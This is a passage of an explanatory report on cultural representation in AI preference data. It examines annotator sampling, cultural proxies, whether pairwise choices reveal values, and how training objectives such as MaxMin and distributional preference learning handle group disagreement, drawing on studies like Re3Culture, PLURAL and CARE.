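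A project could use local categories instead. It could weight Indian annotators by religion, caste and region, and Brazilian ones by whatever matters most in Brazil, then weight the countries by population. This would be more informative than one list of ethnicities for the world, but it would require local expertise, more annotators and asking questions that some people would rather not answer. Eckman and colleagues note that collecting and releasing such details can raise confidentiality concerns.

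Ethnicity is still useful where its categories correspond to real differences in background, as they seem to in DIVE. In several other datasets, however, cultural zone improved predictions beyond what ethnicity achieved.

### One language, many societies

Language has some advantages over ethnicity as a cultural proxy. Researchers can record it without asking a sensitive question, and annotators who work in their own language can judge the wording as well as the content. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) names language and region among the usual proxies in language-technology research, which rarely defines culture explicitly.

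A quota of Spanish speakers could come entirely from Madrid or entirely from Mexico City. Many people also use more than one language. An annotator in Mumbai might speak Marathi at home, Hindi with her neighbours and English at work, and the language recorded for her in the dataset would depend on which task she accepted.

The weight for a language depends on whether its speakers include everyone who speaks it or only those who speak it as a first language. Suppose that 1 per cent of a country's people speak English as their first language and 10 per cent speak it at all, while 20 per cent of the annotators there work in English. The weight for English is 0.05 if only first-language speakers count and 0.5 if all speakers do. Neither weight is obviously right, because people who learned English at school may have little in common with those who grew up speaking it.

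Most tests of language as a proxy for culture have been on models rather than annotators. The results are relevant because developers might hope to cover the world's cultures by covering its languages. That would work only if a model that wrote good Danish also expressed opinions common in Denmark.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested language models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write the answers. They never named a country, so the language of the prompt was the only clue to which population to imagine. Another model labelled each imagined answer as for or against the topic. The researchers then compared the share in favour with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

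They studied three sizes of Google's Gemma and three successive OpenAI models, ending with GPT-4o. Among the Gemma models, those with better language skills matched the surveys better in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, this was clearly true only in English. There was no significant relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the relationship was negative. Five of the six models were closer to American than to local opinion when writing in Dutch, three in Danish, and none in Portuguese.

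With only three models in each family, these trends are fragile, and all six models are now old. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that a model's consistency predicted its match with the surveys better than its language ability did. A model that gives different answers each time can't correlate closely with any population, so some of its apparent distance from Danish or Dutch values is noise. They also discuss the limitations of using language as a proxy. Portuguese prompts, for example, could refer to Portugal or Brazil, whose people differ considerably on the survey.

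More recent models have the same difficulty with countries that share a language. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey of over 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies. They rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then predicted each society's average ratings. The differences they predicted between societies were, on average, less than half the real size.

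The researchers repeated part of the test with prompts in the languages of the original survey. This raised the average correlation between predicted and actual differences by 0.04 to 0.12, from a low starting point. With these prompts, the models sometimes predicted larger differences between societies without becoming more accurate. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided the clearest test, because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic.

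There is evidence that local languages help with some tasks. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reviews earlier work in which prompts in a culture's dominant language drew out relevant knowledge and made culturally appropriate text more likely. Eriksson and colleagues also found a modest benefit. However, a model's fluency is a poor guide to the size of the benefit. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 models on 1,064 questions written for 11 language groups and reports that strong multilingual performance can hide large gaps in cultural knowledge.

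### Mentioning a country and sharing its values

When prompted in a language, a model may write about the countries where people speak it. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions about culture in each of 24 languages. In a typical question, they asked what values shape family life and told the model to choose the place itself. Another model then identified the countries in each answer.

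When the models answered in English, 31 per cent of their references were to countries where English is an official language, the lowest share for any language. The share was 76 per cent in Indonesian and highest in Assamese, at 83 per cent. Japan and the United States dominated the remaining references. The models' 10,560 English answers referred to Japan 2,893 times.

These figures combine all the countries that share an official language, so they can't show whether an answer in Spanish was about Spain or Bolivia. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues acknowledge that countries are an oversimplified proxy for cultures and that many languages are also spoken in places where they aren't official.

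They also looked for the training stage at which the preference for a few countries appears. In English, models with only initial training spread their references more evenly than the finished versions did. For the OLMo models, whose intermediate versions are public, most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. Later training on preferences barely reversed it. Some of the narrowing has therefore already happened by the time a developer reweights annotators. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) similarly describes a loss of cultural content after initial training and calls language alone an insufficient proxy for culture.

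A reply can mention Indonesia throughout and still give advice that many Indonesians would find strange. In The Jakarta Post, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound describes a friend who asked ChatGPT in Indonesian about a family dispute. It replied in perfect Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first, speak directly and consider cutting off relatives who ignored his boundaries. The anthropologist thought this advice neglected the importance of consensus and family harmony in Indonesian life.

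They then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in both languages. One subject was *malu*, which is often translated as "shame" but also involves an awareness of one's place among other people. Someone might feel it after speaking out of turn in front of elders. The models mentioned this social side when asked to define the word, but all three treated it as a private emotion when given a scenario that merely used the word. One typical reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence.

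The models seem to have been able to define *malu* but didn't apply its meaning in their advice, a failure that a test of definitions would miss. The article doesn't give the number of questions or the model versions, and its description of the advice as American is the writer's own judgment. In a stronger test, Indonesians from different regions and generations would compare the replies, and some might welcome advice to set boundaries. But they could choose only among the replies they were shown, and weighting their choices wouldn't produce a better one.

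### What balanced recruitment can do

Stratified sampling, with a quota for each group, remains one of the few affordable ways to make sure a minority is in the data at all. If a group makes up 2 per cent of a population, a random pool of 100 people will contain none of its members 13 per cent of the time, and fewer than five about 95 per cent of the time.

Balancing also makes it possible to compare the groups. With 980 annotators from A and 20 from B, the difference between their preferences for X has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Splitting the same total evenly, with 500 from each, reduces the standard error to 3 points. Without such a comparison, developers wouldn't know that the tie in the worked case came from two groups with opposite preferences.

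Targeted recruitment can save a lot of money. A project that recruited at random would need about 10,000 people to find 200 members of a 2 per cent minority. At Community Alignment's lowest rate, paying each person for an hour would cost $280,000, compared with $5,600 for the 200 alone. Locating those 200 would add to the second figure, but probably not enough to close the gap.

Sampling groups equally is less efficient for estimating a population average than sampling them in proportion to their size. If the population is 98 per cent A and 2 per cent B, a pool of 500 from each group needs weights of 1.96 for A and 0.04 for B, which gives an effective sample size of about 520 rather than 1,000. That loss of precision is reasonable if the developers want to learn how B differs from A, but wasteful if they only want the average.

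*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends recording annotators' attributes so that developers can balance assignments and apply weights later. Someone who disagrees with weighting annotators to match a model's users could also use these records to reweight the results to match the people it affects, provided that the dataset keeps each annotator's choices and not just the majority's.

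| Method | What it corrects | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling by group | too few annotators from a recorded group | which members of the group sign up |
| Weighting by group | a recorded group's share of the average | unrepresentative members, and opposed preferences within the average |
| Raking on several attributes | the share of each attribute | the shares of their combinations |
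| More annotators recruited in the same way | random error | bias in who signs up |

Developers can check whether a group's annotators are representative by asking them a few questions that a good national survey has already asked the same group. If 60 per cent of group B attends religious services every week but only 20 per cent of its annotators do, the annotators are unrepresentative in at least one respect. The developers could then check whether annotators who attend often prefer different replies, and recruit more of them if so.

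## Do choices between responses reveal people's values?

Even with a perfectly representative pool, developers must still work out what the annotators' choices mean. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as one reply over another. A value is a standard, such as duty to one's parents, that a person applies in many situations. Two people with different values can prefer the same reply, and someone can prefer a reply that goes against their values because it is clearer or more practical.

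### One dilemma, four kinds of evidence

Suppose a user writes, "I have a job offer abroad, but my mother is ill and wants me to stay." Reply X suggests staying for now and explains how to ask the employer for more time. Reply Y suggests taking the job and paying for care at home. Mei, an annotator in Singapore, picks X. The developers could also have asked her for other kinds of evidence about her values.

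| Evidence | What Mei supplies | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answer | family and work are both "very important" to her | what she would do when they conflict |
| Choice between responses | X over Y | whether duty, practical detail or tone decided it |
| Ranked priorities | care for parents above career | what care requires, since sending money home might count |
| Written reason | "X gives the user a way to keep the job open" | what else influenced her that she took for granted or didn't notice |

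People's choices between responses can conflict with their values. For example, Mei could rank care for parents first and still pick response Y over response X, which favoured caring for parents, because X sounded patronising. A developer who inferred her values from that choice would get them backwards.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Alignment researchers often treat preferences and values as the same thing. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent did not refer to any specific group whose values a model should follow. They trace the use of preferences as a stand-in to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can infer people's goals from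 their behaviour.

The review sampled papers that cite four much-cited papers on training models with human feedback, so a high share of them were likely to use preferences. The reviewers also found it hard to judge whether a paper defined values. Pairs of them agreed 75 per cent of the time, but two people who each answered "no" at random for 79 per cent of papers would agree 67 per cent of the time, so the exact share of papers that define values is uncertain. The papers date from 2016 to 2024, so the review can't show whether practice has improved since.

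A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model shows what can go wrong when preferences stand in for values. Suppose an annotator's reward gap depends on two qualities of the replies:

r_X − r_Y = a(d_X − d_Y) + b(h_X − h_Y)

Here d is how far a reply favours family duty, h is how much practical help it gives, and a and b are the weights the annotator puts on each. If one reply in every pair is one unit higher than the other on both d and h, the choices can be used to estimate only the sum a + b. An annotator who cares only about duty (a = 1, b = 0) and one who cares only about help (a = 0, b = 1) will each pick the higher reply 73 per cent of the time. If a new pair has one reply that is one unit higher on d but one unit lower on h, the first annotator will still pick that reply 73 per cent of the time, but the second will pick it only 27 per cent of the time. A reward model could therefore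 fit all the earlier choices and still mispredict how one of these annotators would choose in the new pair.

The reasons people gave in PRISM suggest that this problem arises in practice. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, the paper that introduced Re3Culture, examined PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects, where values should matter most. A language model sorted the reasons participants gave for their preferences. Helpfulness came up in 55.7 per cent of the comments, factual accuracy in 29.5 per cent, fluency in 17.4 per cent and agreement with the participant's values in 11.4 per cent. People did not mention values steadily more often as the replies differed more in the values they expressed. From the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences to the quarter with the largest, the shares were 5.7, 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 per cent.

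These figures probably understate the influence of values. Mei might call X "more helpful" because it gives weight to her duty to her mother, and a classifier could not detect that reason.

### Asking for the truth

People can also use the same word for different values. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an ideal AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, followed by a helpful and friendly manner, at 23 per cent.

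Most people who wanted truthfulness asked only for "facts" or "accuracy", but those who elaborated had different ideas of how to reach the truth. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts, and a smaller group referred to science, peer review or fact-checking. Others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and objected to censorship. On a question where most experts agree and a vocal minority doesn't, these groups could want quite different replies.

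Someone who values truth can also choose a false reply without knowing it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 randomly sampled PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda. These are only a few cases, but they show that a choice can depend on what someone believes as well as what they value.

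Some participants added conditions, for example that a model should never sound human unless the user asks it to. A single choice between two replies can't record such a rule. Participants also disagreed about whether models should behave like humans. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 131 wanted it and 76 didn't.

Written instructions also have limits. They averaged 40 words, so they show what came to mind first, and people may have left out qualities they took for granted. Two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49). Participants from Latin America were about 13 percentage points less likely to ask for truthfulness, but the analysis was exploratory, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that such differences might disappear if researchers asked about truthfulness directly.

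### How Re3Culture records priorities

Re3Culture asks people to rank their values in particular situations. It recruited over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with more than 150 from each. It accepted people whose nationality, ethnicity, country and length of residence, main language, family background and self-described cultural identity together indicated a lasting connection to the culture. This makes it clearer whom the data describe, but it probably excludes many migrants and people of mixed background. Within each country, Re3Culture sought a range of ages, genders and, where relevant, regions or ethnic groups.

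Each participant completed two standard questionnaires, one based on Schwartz's ten values and one on Hofstede's dimensions. They then chose a topic, such as family and kinship, wrote three to five principles about how people in their culture should behave, and ranked the principles by importance.

Participants next chose a question to answer. The candidates came from chatbot logs and earlier datasets, and GPT-5.2 had removed those that were purely factual or unrealistic. Participants kept a question only if they rated it at least 4 for cultural importance, distinctiveness and realism. They then picked the values that mattered to the question, ranked them, wrote a response guided by the ranking and listed responses that would be inappropriate.

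They did this based on both what their community expects and what they personally think. Mei could report that people around her would expect the user to stay, but that she herself would go.

The dataset contains over 20,000 principles and answers to over 6,000 questions. Like D3CODE, it favours material on which people are likely to differ, so it does not represent everyday requests well. The selections differed modestly between countries. The share of questions about religion was about two percentage points higher in the Singaporean selections than the four-country average, and the share about family was about one point higher in the Chinese selections.

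### From questionnaires to situations

If a questionnaire captured the values that guide people's judgments, it should predict how they rank values in a particular situation. To test this, the researchers used a language model to translate each participant's ranked values into Schwartz's ten values. They then checked whether the questionnaire gave the same order for pairs of values that the participant had ranked differently. It did so about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Questionnaires from people with very different profiles matched the participant's rankings less often, so a person's own answers carry some information about their rankings.

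The test was hard because the questionnaire has only 21 items, about two for each value, and the translation by a language model adds errors. The test also covered only values that participants had already judged relevant, so it didn't measure how well the questionnaire predicts which values will come up. A longer questionnaire might do better. Even so, a gain of three correct pairs in every hundred is a weak basis for deciding how to answer the user with the ill mother.

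The order of values also changed with the topic. Averaged across the four countries, conformity received more weight than self-direction on questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), but less on personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). Because these averages cover different questions, they don't show that any one person reversed their ranking. Participants also chose from a different list of values for each question, which may account for some of the change. Whatever the cause, a developer who used one national ranking for every topic would have the order wrong on one of these two.

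Similar answers can rest on different values too. A participant from Singapore and one from China both thought media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean emphasised accurate and verifiable information, while the Chinese participant emphasised social harm, public safety and order. If a company published a true story that caused panic, these priorities could lead to opposite conclusions. The paper presents this as a case and doesn't report how often this happens, so the example doesn't show a general difference between the two countries.

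Another test shows how hard it is to infer a person's ranking of values from a written response. Participants were told to rank their values and then write a response that followed them. An AI judge rated 95.3 per cent of the responses as fitting the values, but only 34.9 per cent as clearly following their order. When the researchers swapped the top two values and left the responses unchanged, 84.5 per cent still fitted. The drop suggests that the order makes some difference, but most responses were compatible with more than one ranking. The instructions also explain some of the agreement, since they told participants to follow their values.

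All four samples are small and Asian, and China, Japan and South Korea share a history of Confucian influence. Nobody yet knows whether the same patterns hold in Nigeria or Peru. Even in a random sample of 150 people, a percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, and for a subgroup of 30 the margin is about 18 points. Broad recruitment within each country also matters, because the average difference between demographic groups within a country on Schwartz's questionnaire was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between countries.

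### Simulated participants

Re3Culture also tested whether language models could replace its participants. Telling a model which culture and demographic group to imitate brought its answers closer to those of real people, but even small random samples of participants from the same culture were closer. The simulated people also varied less than real ones.

In nearly all the cultures tested, the simulations were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants personally believed. A simulated Mei would be more likely to recommend staying with the mother if her community expects that answer, whatever the real Mei thinks. The simulations also tended to match adults under 45 better than older ones, and in Singapore they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

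This is a problem for projects that build cultural data from simulations. *CAReDiO* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier project with the same lead author as Re3Culture, used models to play members of 15 cultures. The method favours replies that the simulated members strongly associate with their culture and that people from other cultures would be unlikely to give. Models trained on as few as 200 of the resulting examples did better on cultural tests than models trained on earlier datasets. But selecting typical and distinctive replies can't restore the variety that simulation leaves out.

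### From survey answers to training data

Value surveys cover far more people and countries than Re3Culture, so many researchers start with them instead. GlobalOpinionQA, from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's global surveys with the answers people gave in each country. Researchers can put the same questions to a model and see which countries' answers its own resemble. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) still uses the dataset, testing models on 2,088 of its questions, each with answers from about 14 countries on average.

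A model's survey answers may not be stable enough for such comparisons. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the answer options, or changed whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Reversing the options could therefore make a model appear to move from one country's opinions to another's.

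Prompting the models to answer as people from particular countries didn't solve the problem. With one published prompt, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt tuned on example answers, they were still 1.94 times as far.

Khan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others when the scale had no neutral option, but chose neutral every time when they added one. Similarly, if human annotators have to pick between two replies they like equally, the dataset will record a preference they don't have.

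All these models are old, and newer ones may answer more consistently. The results are also about models' survey answers, so they don't undermine surveys of people, though wording and format affect people's answers too.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) created training data from the answers in a joint release of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries. They kept the questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about respondents' habits or perceptions of the world. They then selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. They gave a language model each person's demographic profile and answers, and had it write everyday dilemmas, each with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they wouldn't. This produced roughly 500,000 synthetic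 preferences.

To test the data, Agarwal and colleagues tuned a separate copy of a small Llama model for each of five countries. They gave the models 900 workplace and social dilemmas and had another model score the replies on nine cultural dimensions. Tuning brought the scores closer to each country's, cutting the average error by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the tuned model's reply more typical of their country's values about 66 per cent of the time. The result for Brazil alone, 58 per cent, could be due to chance.

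The weak step in PLURAL is using survey answers to infer which reply a person would prefer. No respondent saw either reply. A language model guessed which one they would choose, using the kind of general answers that barely predicted people's priorities in Re3Culture. The evaluators judged what was typical of their country, not what they preferred themselves, so their judgments support PLURAL as a source of national tendencies more than as a record of 2,000 people's preferences. After training, the tuned models also kept only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' actual profiles.

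The data include views that many developers would not want a model to adopt. For respondents who said that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains replies defending that position. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide what to do about such views.

### The case for pairwise choices

Choices between responses are much quicker to collect than ranked values and written answers. Re3Culture's 700 participants answered about nine questions each, and each question took several steps. An annotator who only has to click on a reply can judge many more replies in the same time, so the same budget covers more people and more situations.

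Choices also show how people react to specific wording. Mei's ranking of care above career is consistent with a reply that tells the user to stay, one that suggests bringing the mother along, and one that makes the user feel guilty for asking. Only her reaction to the actual replies shows which she would accept. A survey designer would probably not think to ask about all of them.

Developers can also use choices in training without much further work. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale criticize pairwise comparisons but grant that they are computationally convenient. By contrast, annotators in *The urban right to AI* (2026) judged AI-generated images on several criteria and could give a neutral answer. Because DPO needs a preferred and a rejected item, the project had to reduce each set of judgments to a single label before training.

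A choice between two replies is the most direct evidence available of which one people like, and a developer who only wants to know that may not need to know why they chose it. The reason matters when the developer applies the result to a different situation, as a reward model always does, or describes it as a finding about a culture's values.

Better-designed pairs would make the reason for a choice easier to infer. Two replies to the user with the ill mother could have the same length, tone and amount of practical detail, and differ only in whether they put the mother or the job first. Letting annotators declare a tie would show when they don't care about the difference. Even then, their choices couldn't reveal support for a reply that nobody had written.

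A project could also ask some annotators to rank the relevant values or reflect on their own standpoint. Its developers could then compare the answers with the annotators' choices. If Mei's choices follow her ranking only when both replies are equally practical, the developers will know that practical detail can outweigh duty in her choices.

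## What does training do with the differences in the data?

When a dataset shows that two groups prefer different replies, developers still have to decide what training should maximise. The same data can produce quite different models depending on that decision.

Take the user who has a job offer abroad and an ill mother. Reply X advises staying, reply Y advises taking the job, and reply Z explains how to make either choice work. Group A makes up 80 per cent of the population and group B the other 20 per cent. A separate reward model for each group gives these invented scores:

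| Reply | Reward for A | Reward for B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (stay) | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Y (go) | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Z (either) | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

### Four things to maximise

Ordinary training uses one averaged reward. It maximises

Σ p_g E[r_g] − β × KL

where p_g is group g's share of the population, E[r_g] is the average reward that the model's replies earn from group g, and β × KL is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. X has the highest average, so training favours it. (Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to everyone's choices together averages the choices rather than the rewards, but it puts these three replies in the same order.)

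Averaging favours the compromise reply, Z, when A's share is between one third and two thirds. When A's share is 80 per cent, B's members get the reply they like least. If two equal groups have opposite preferences and nobody has written a compromise reply, the average shows no preference, as in the earlier weighting example.

A developer can instead train a separate model for each group, maximising for each one

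E[r_g] − β × KL

With a separate model for each group, users in A get X, users in B get Y, and both groups receive a reward of 3. This divides the data, so B's model learns from far fewer choices. The developer also has to know which group each user belongs to, or let users pick a version. A member of B who would prefer X still gets Y, because each model averages over its own group.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains one model to protect the worst-off group. It maximises

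min_g E[r_g] − β × KL

where min_g picks out the group with the lowest average reward. X and Y each leave one group with 0, while Z gives both groups 2, so training favours Z. The method can sort annotators into groups by their patterns of choices, so it doesn't depend on a form that asks for ethnicity or nationality.

Finding the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, but Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero. If ten points are added to all of B's rewards, the lower of the two groups' rewards is 3 for X and 2 for Z, so MaxMin favours X. Developers have to set a common zero, perhaps by measuring each group's gain over the starting model, but people's choices don't determine which zero is fair.

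The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If DIVE's 30 groups all had the same true average reward, the lowest of 30 equally precise estimates would typically be about two standard errors too low. Training would then prioritize whichever group had the lowest estimate by chance.

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2024, gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that X beats Y is

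Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ_X² + σ_Y²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Developers can then penalise replies that divide people, for example by maximising

E[μ − λσ] − β × KL

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the example, σ is 1.2 for X and Y and zero for Z. Training favours X if λ is below one third and Z if it is above.

This method doesn't need groups, which helps when nobody recorded the division that matters. But it can't identify who dislikes X, and careless clicks widen the curve just as real disagreement does. A single pair of replies also isn't enough to estimate the spread, so the model must infer σ from patterns across many comparisons.

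### A separate model for each group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, say that frameworks for pluralistic alignment are still largely theoretical. They used real ratings to test the second option, a model for each group, and compared its effects with those of more technical choices.

The participants were 1,095 people recruited through Prolific: 563 in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who didn't give a country. Each person scored five replies on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–reply pairs, with about three annotators per pair.

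The prompts all concern gender, and many come from collections designed to draw out bad answers. One is a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. A small model without safety filtering wrote the replies, sometimes after being told to answer as someone who believes in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. Whether people agree about such replies may not predict whether they agree about ordinary ones.

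Ali and colleagues report that men rated replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did, but this figure is a difference in odds. If 40 per cent of women called a reply toxic, about 35 per cent of otherwise similar men would. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27 per cent higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44 per cent higher for Black annotators than for White annotators. If 40 per cent of White annotators gave a reply a high rating, about 49 per cent of otherwise similar Black annotators would.

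Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity or stereotypical bias, so the experiment is more informative about gender, politics and ethnicity than about national culture.

Members of the same group often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black annotators, and was 0.38 for both men and women. A model trained on women's ratings learns an average of quite different opinions.

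The researchers used DPO to tune seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. When they compared two groups, they used the same number of ratings from each. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' replies. The table shows the differences between pairs of training methods, averaged over the seven models.

| Choice | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| women's ratings instead of men's | toxicity | −0.035 |
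| liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White annotators' ratings instead of Black annotators' | emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| five-point scale instead of two-point | toxicity | −0.044 |
| every rating instead of the majority vote | toxicity | −0.084 |
| every rating instead of unanimous ones only | toxicity | −0.203 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, training on both qualities | toxicity | −0.139 |

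Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores several of the model's replies to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the average. "Group" refers to this set of replies, not to a group of people.

The annotators' identity affected the trained models, but how the researchers processed the ratings often mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untuned models, about 53 per cent more than the 0.158 reduction from majority voting. The gap between the two methods is more than twice the gap between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

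Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement contains information about safety. But a fifth method, averaging the ratings of each reply, reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, even though an average doesn't show who disagreed with whom. Using one annotator's rating per reply reduced it by only 0.146. Perhaps the benefit comes mostly from reducing noise, since an average of three ratings is more reliable than one. Unanimous ratings may also have done poorly because there was too little data, as annotators gave identical ratings to only about 15 per cent of the pairs.

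They also conclude that inclusive methods improve safety. The experiments support keeping all the ratings a project has collected, whoever gave them, but didn't compare a diverse pool of annotators with a narrow one of the same size.

### Less toxic by whose standard?

A lower toxicity score is an improvement only if one accepts the scorer's standard of toxicity. GPT-4o-mini scored every model in the experiment, including those trained on data from groups that disagree about what is toxic. Two human experts checked 50 replies and agreed with its scores 85 per cent of the time, but this can't show whether conservatives or Black Americans would have agreed as often.

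On emotional awareness, Black annotators gave higher ratings than White annotators, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to the models trained on Black annotators' ratings. Generous annotators may rate more mediocre replies as good, which would weaken the training signal. Or GPT-4o-mini's scoring may be closer to White annotators' judgments. Researchers could test this by asking people from both groups to compare replies from the models trained on each group's ratings. If Black users preferred the models trained on Black annotators' ratings, the lower scores would reflect GPT-4o-mini's scoring more than the quality of the models' replies.

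### Whether group differences spread to other subjects

Models trained on different groups' ratings differed clearly only in the quality being rated. Using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's had no clear effect on the models' emotional awareness, and using liberals' or White annotators' ratings of emotional awareness had no clear effect on toxicity.

An experiment described in a forum post, without peer review, tested whether a model that learns from, for example, Britons' choices in neutral conversations also moves towards British opinions on politics or religion. The experimenters kept only the PRISM conversations with no set subject. They used DPO to tune four copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on about 600 preference pairs from one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). They then compared the models' answers to GlobalOpinionQA's survey questions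 with people's answers in each country.

The models did not move reliably towards the country that supplied their training choices. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models were about 0.02 closer to their own country than to the other three on average, while the Chilean and Mexican models were 0.03 and 0.02 further away. The intervals for all four differences included zero. All four models were closer to American and British opinion (about 0.74) than to Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72), so the signs of the differences aren't evidence of even a weak training effect. A model that had learned nothing about any country from its training pairs would show much the same pattern. The British model was slightly closer to Chilean opinion than the Chilean model was.

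The models differed slightly in style, with the American model using more colons and the British one more question marks. But a classifier used to tell their replies apart was right only 53 per cent of the time, and its results varied widely between test runs, so it did no better than guessing.

The null result is weak evidence against such transfer, because a model of this size may have learned little from 600 pairs, some with ratings only two points apart on PRISM's 100-point scale. A larger model with more data might show an effect, but developers have no reason so far to expect one.

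### Native speakers' judgments

Training can also use annotators' cultural knowledge more directly. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) aimed to make models better at answering questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. They collected 3,490 questions about customs, everyday knowledge, proverbs and similar subjects, and had native speakers rate replies from nine models from 1 to 10. They then paired the highest- and lowest-rated replies to each question for training.

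The table shows scores on 150 test questions per culture, asked in that culture's language, before and after training with DPO. GPT-4o scored each reply against a human reference answer, and its scores correlated at 0.93 with native speakers' ratings.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
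| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps models that already have some knowledge of a culture and does little for those that don't. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, but Llama's fit it less well, because Llama started almost as low as Mistral in Chinese and gained more than any other model in the table.

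Llama's Japanese score rose from 2.63 to 5.69 after developers continued its initial training on Japanese text and taught it to follow Japanese instructions. Preference training on CARE then added only 0.32. Preference training can make a model more likely to use what it knows, but it's a slow way to teach facts about Japan.

The cultural content of the pairs also mattered more for Llama in Chinese than in Arabic. In Chinese, Llama scored 4.89 when trained on CARE and 4.16 when trained on a translated version of UltraFeedback, a larger general-purpose preference dataset. In Arabic, it scored 3.87 with CARE and 3.88 with UltraFeedback.

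Only two Chinese speakers, two Arabic speakers and five Japanese speakers supplied the main ratings. A second set of annotators, who rated 75 questions each, agreed closely with them (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92). Agreement was far higher than in the toxicity experiments, partly because Guo and colleagues excluded very controversial questions. They wanted subjects on which members of a culture broadly agree. For example, one question was whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, and the reference answer was that some do and many don't.

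CARE shows that a few native speakers can improve a model's answers to questions that have a widely accepted answer in their culture. It doesn't test what happens when Chinese annotators disagree with each other about whether to leave an ill mother.

### Better matches, fewer differences

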